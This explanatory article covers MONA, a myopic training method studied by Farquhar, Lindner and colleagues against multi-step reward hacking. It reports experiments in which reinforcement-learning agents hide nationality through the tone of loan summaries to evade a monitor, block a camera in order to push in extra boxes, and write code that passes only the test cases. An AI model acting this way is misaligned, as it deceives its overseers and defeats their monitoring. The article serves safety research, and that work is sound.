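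Over five runs, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored nearly perfectly, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, these agents' scores dropped sharply. The agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

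The penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. When the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality in one experiment, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still conveyed it indirectly. The researchers suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

MONA gave the agents no reward for including useful facts in the summary. Lindner told Filan that this probably did no harm because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so an agent could repeat everything relevant. For longer documents, the overseer would probably also have to judge whether a summary contained the right information.

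### Varying the horizon and the approval

The third experiment used a 4-by-4 grid, which let the researchers study longer plans. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more than intended by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

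The researchers calculated a policy that pushes in only one box and used the expected return under that policy as the approval. An agent with a horizon of one step learned the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, agents learned the undesired strategy, first from starting positions where it took few steps and eventually from all of them.

This approval came from a perfect expert, which a real designer would not have, so the researchers added random noise to imitate a weaker overseer. With very noisy approval, an agent with a short horizon often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon let it succeed without obstructing the camera. Lindner put the workable range of horizons at roughly 5 to 15 steps. The range narrows as approval gets worse, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes, while the undesired strategy takes as many steps as before.

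With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the undesired strategy better than it did with very noisy approval. Longer horizons were safe in another variation, where obstructing the camera took more boxes. A designer can't rely on a longer horizon being safe without knowing how many steps an undiscovered strategy would take.

Random noise is a mild test, as Lindner acknowledged. An overseer who makes the same mistake every time could consistently approve the first step of an undesired plan.

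A longer horizon does not always bring a higher return, either. Suppose an agent chooses between one path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and another with rewards of −1, 10 and −100.

| Horizon | First path | Second path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | First |

The one-step agent chooses correctly by luck. In other cases, the first step of an undesired plan may happen to look good by itself, so Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that a short horizon prevents multi-step reward hacking.

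The researchers repeated the grid experiment with neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from their published data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the undesired strategy 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA used the undesired strategy 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected agents that began training with the undesired strategy.

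In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried to coordinate but ended up bidding to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The result was unclear because there was no undesired behaviour for MONA to prevent.

### Approval must not come from outcomes

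An overseer could judge a step by letting another agent finish the task and seeing how well that agent does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent being trained was still myopic, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality in its decisions.

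Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The table runs roughly from the safest method to the least safe.

| How the overseer forms its approval | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help with its own plan | The agent can't go beyond plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer has to see why the action helps |
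| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it is undeserved |
| Finishes the task itself and looks at the reward | The agent can steer it into completing an undesired plan |
| Lets the agent finish in an accurate simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

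Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the agent can still surpass its overseer.

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that even an overseer who only imagines the future can reintroduce outcomes into the agent's training. Filan developed this objection in the interview, arguing that an overseer might approve the first step of an undesired plan if they correctly predict a high reward but not the improper way the agent will earn it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward, or who foresees both the reward and the improper method, will not approve that step. Lindner agreed that such mistaken approval could happen, especially with a prediction market, but expected it to be uncommon when a person thinks through the plan. The team has no general method for designing approval that avoids this problem.

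### Costs and objections

The overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They accept this limitation for strongly superhuman systems whose reward may be wrong, but in 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time.

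Filan was less sure that MONA would rule out Move 37, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner welcomed the idea and compared it to supervising research, where recognising a good proposal is easier than thinking of one.

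MONA also does not address single-step reward hacking. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that handled only the cases in their tests, though the penalty for long programs discouraged this. The authors argue that an agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer in a single step and usually does less damage. Whether this holds depends on the size of a step, which can be anything from one click to a day's work. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo.

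In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge another gap. Myopic training removes an incentive to plan undesired behaviour, but a capable model may already have its own goals and choose a step that commits it to them later. They don't think this is inevitable, but they consider it a reasonable concern.

A reader of the post asked whether an agent trained to use a computer would just learn to impress its judges. A co-author replied that the overseer could see the history of the task and the immediate result of each action, and so could approve a correction after a mistake. The co-author expected such an agent to be inefficient at times but not useless.

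### Follow-up work and use in language models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, lists myopic training as one measure against undesired behaviour that overseers can't detect. According to the paper, a simple version could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, and a very powerful agent could still exploit approval.

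Chatbot training is often close to MONA already, because people usually rate one response at a time. For longer tasks, Lindner suggests judging an agent's approach after perhaps an hour of work, instead of judging the result after a day. Scoring individual steps does not prevent undesired plans if the agent still maximises the sum of the scores. In the first two experiments, the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also received step-by-step scores and still learned such plans.

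In June 2025, Lindner said the main thing missing from the project was a realistic demonstration. The team had tried more complex coding tasks but could not get multi-step reinforcement learning to work well on language models at the time. By then, most of the team had moved on to other projects.

Heath's study kept the grid world but replaced the perfect expert with approval learned from data. One classifier predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of the undesired strategy, and the difference between the two was the approval. The best agent trained on this approval never used the undesired strategy but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity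 to hack its reward, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.
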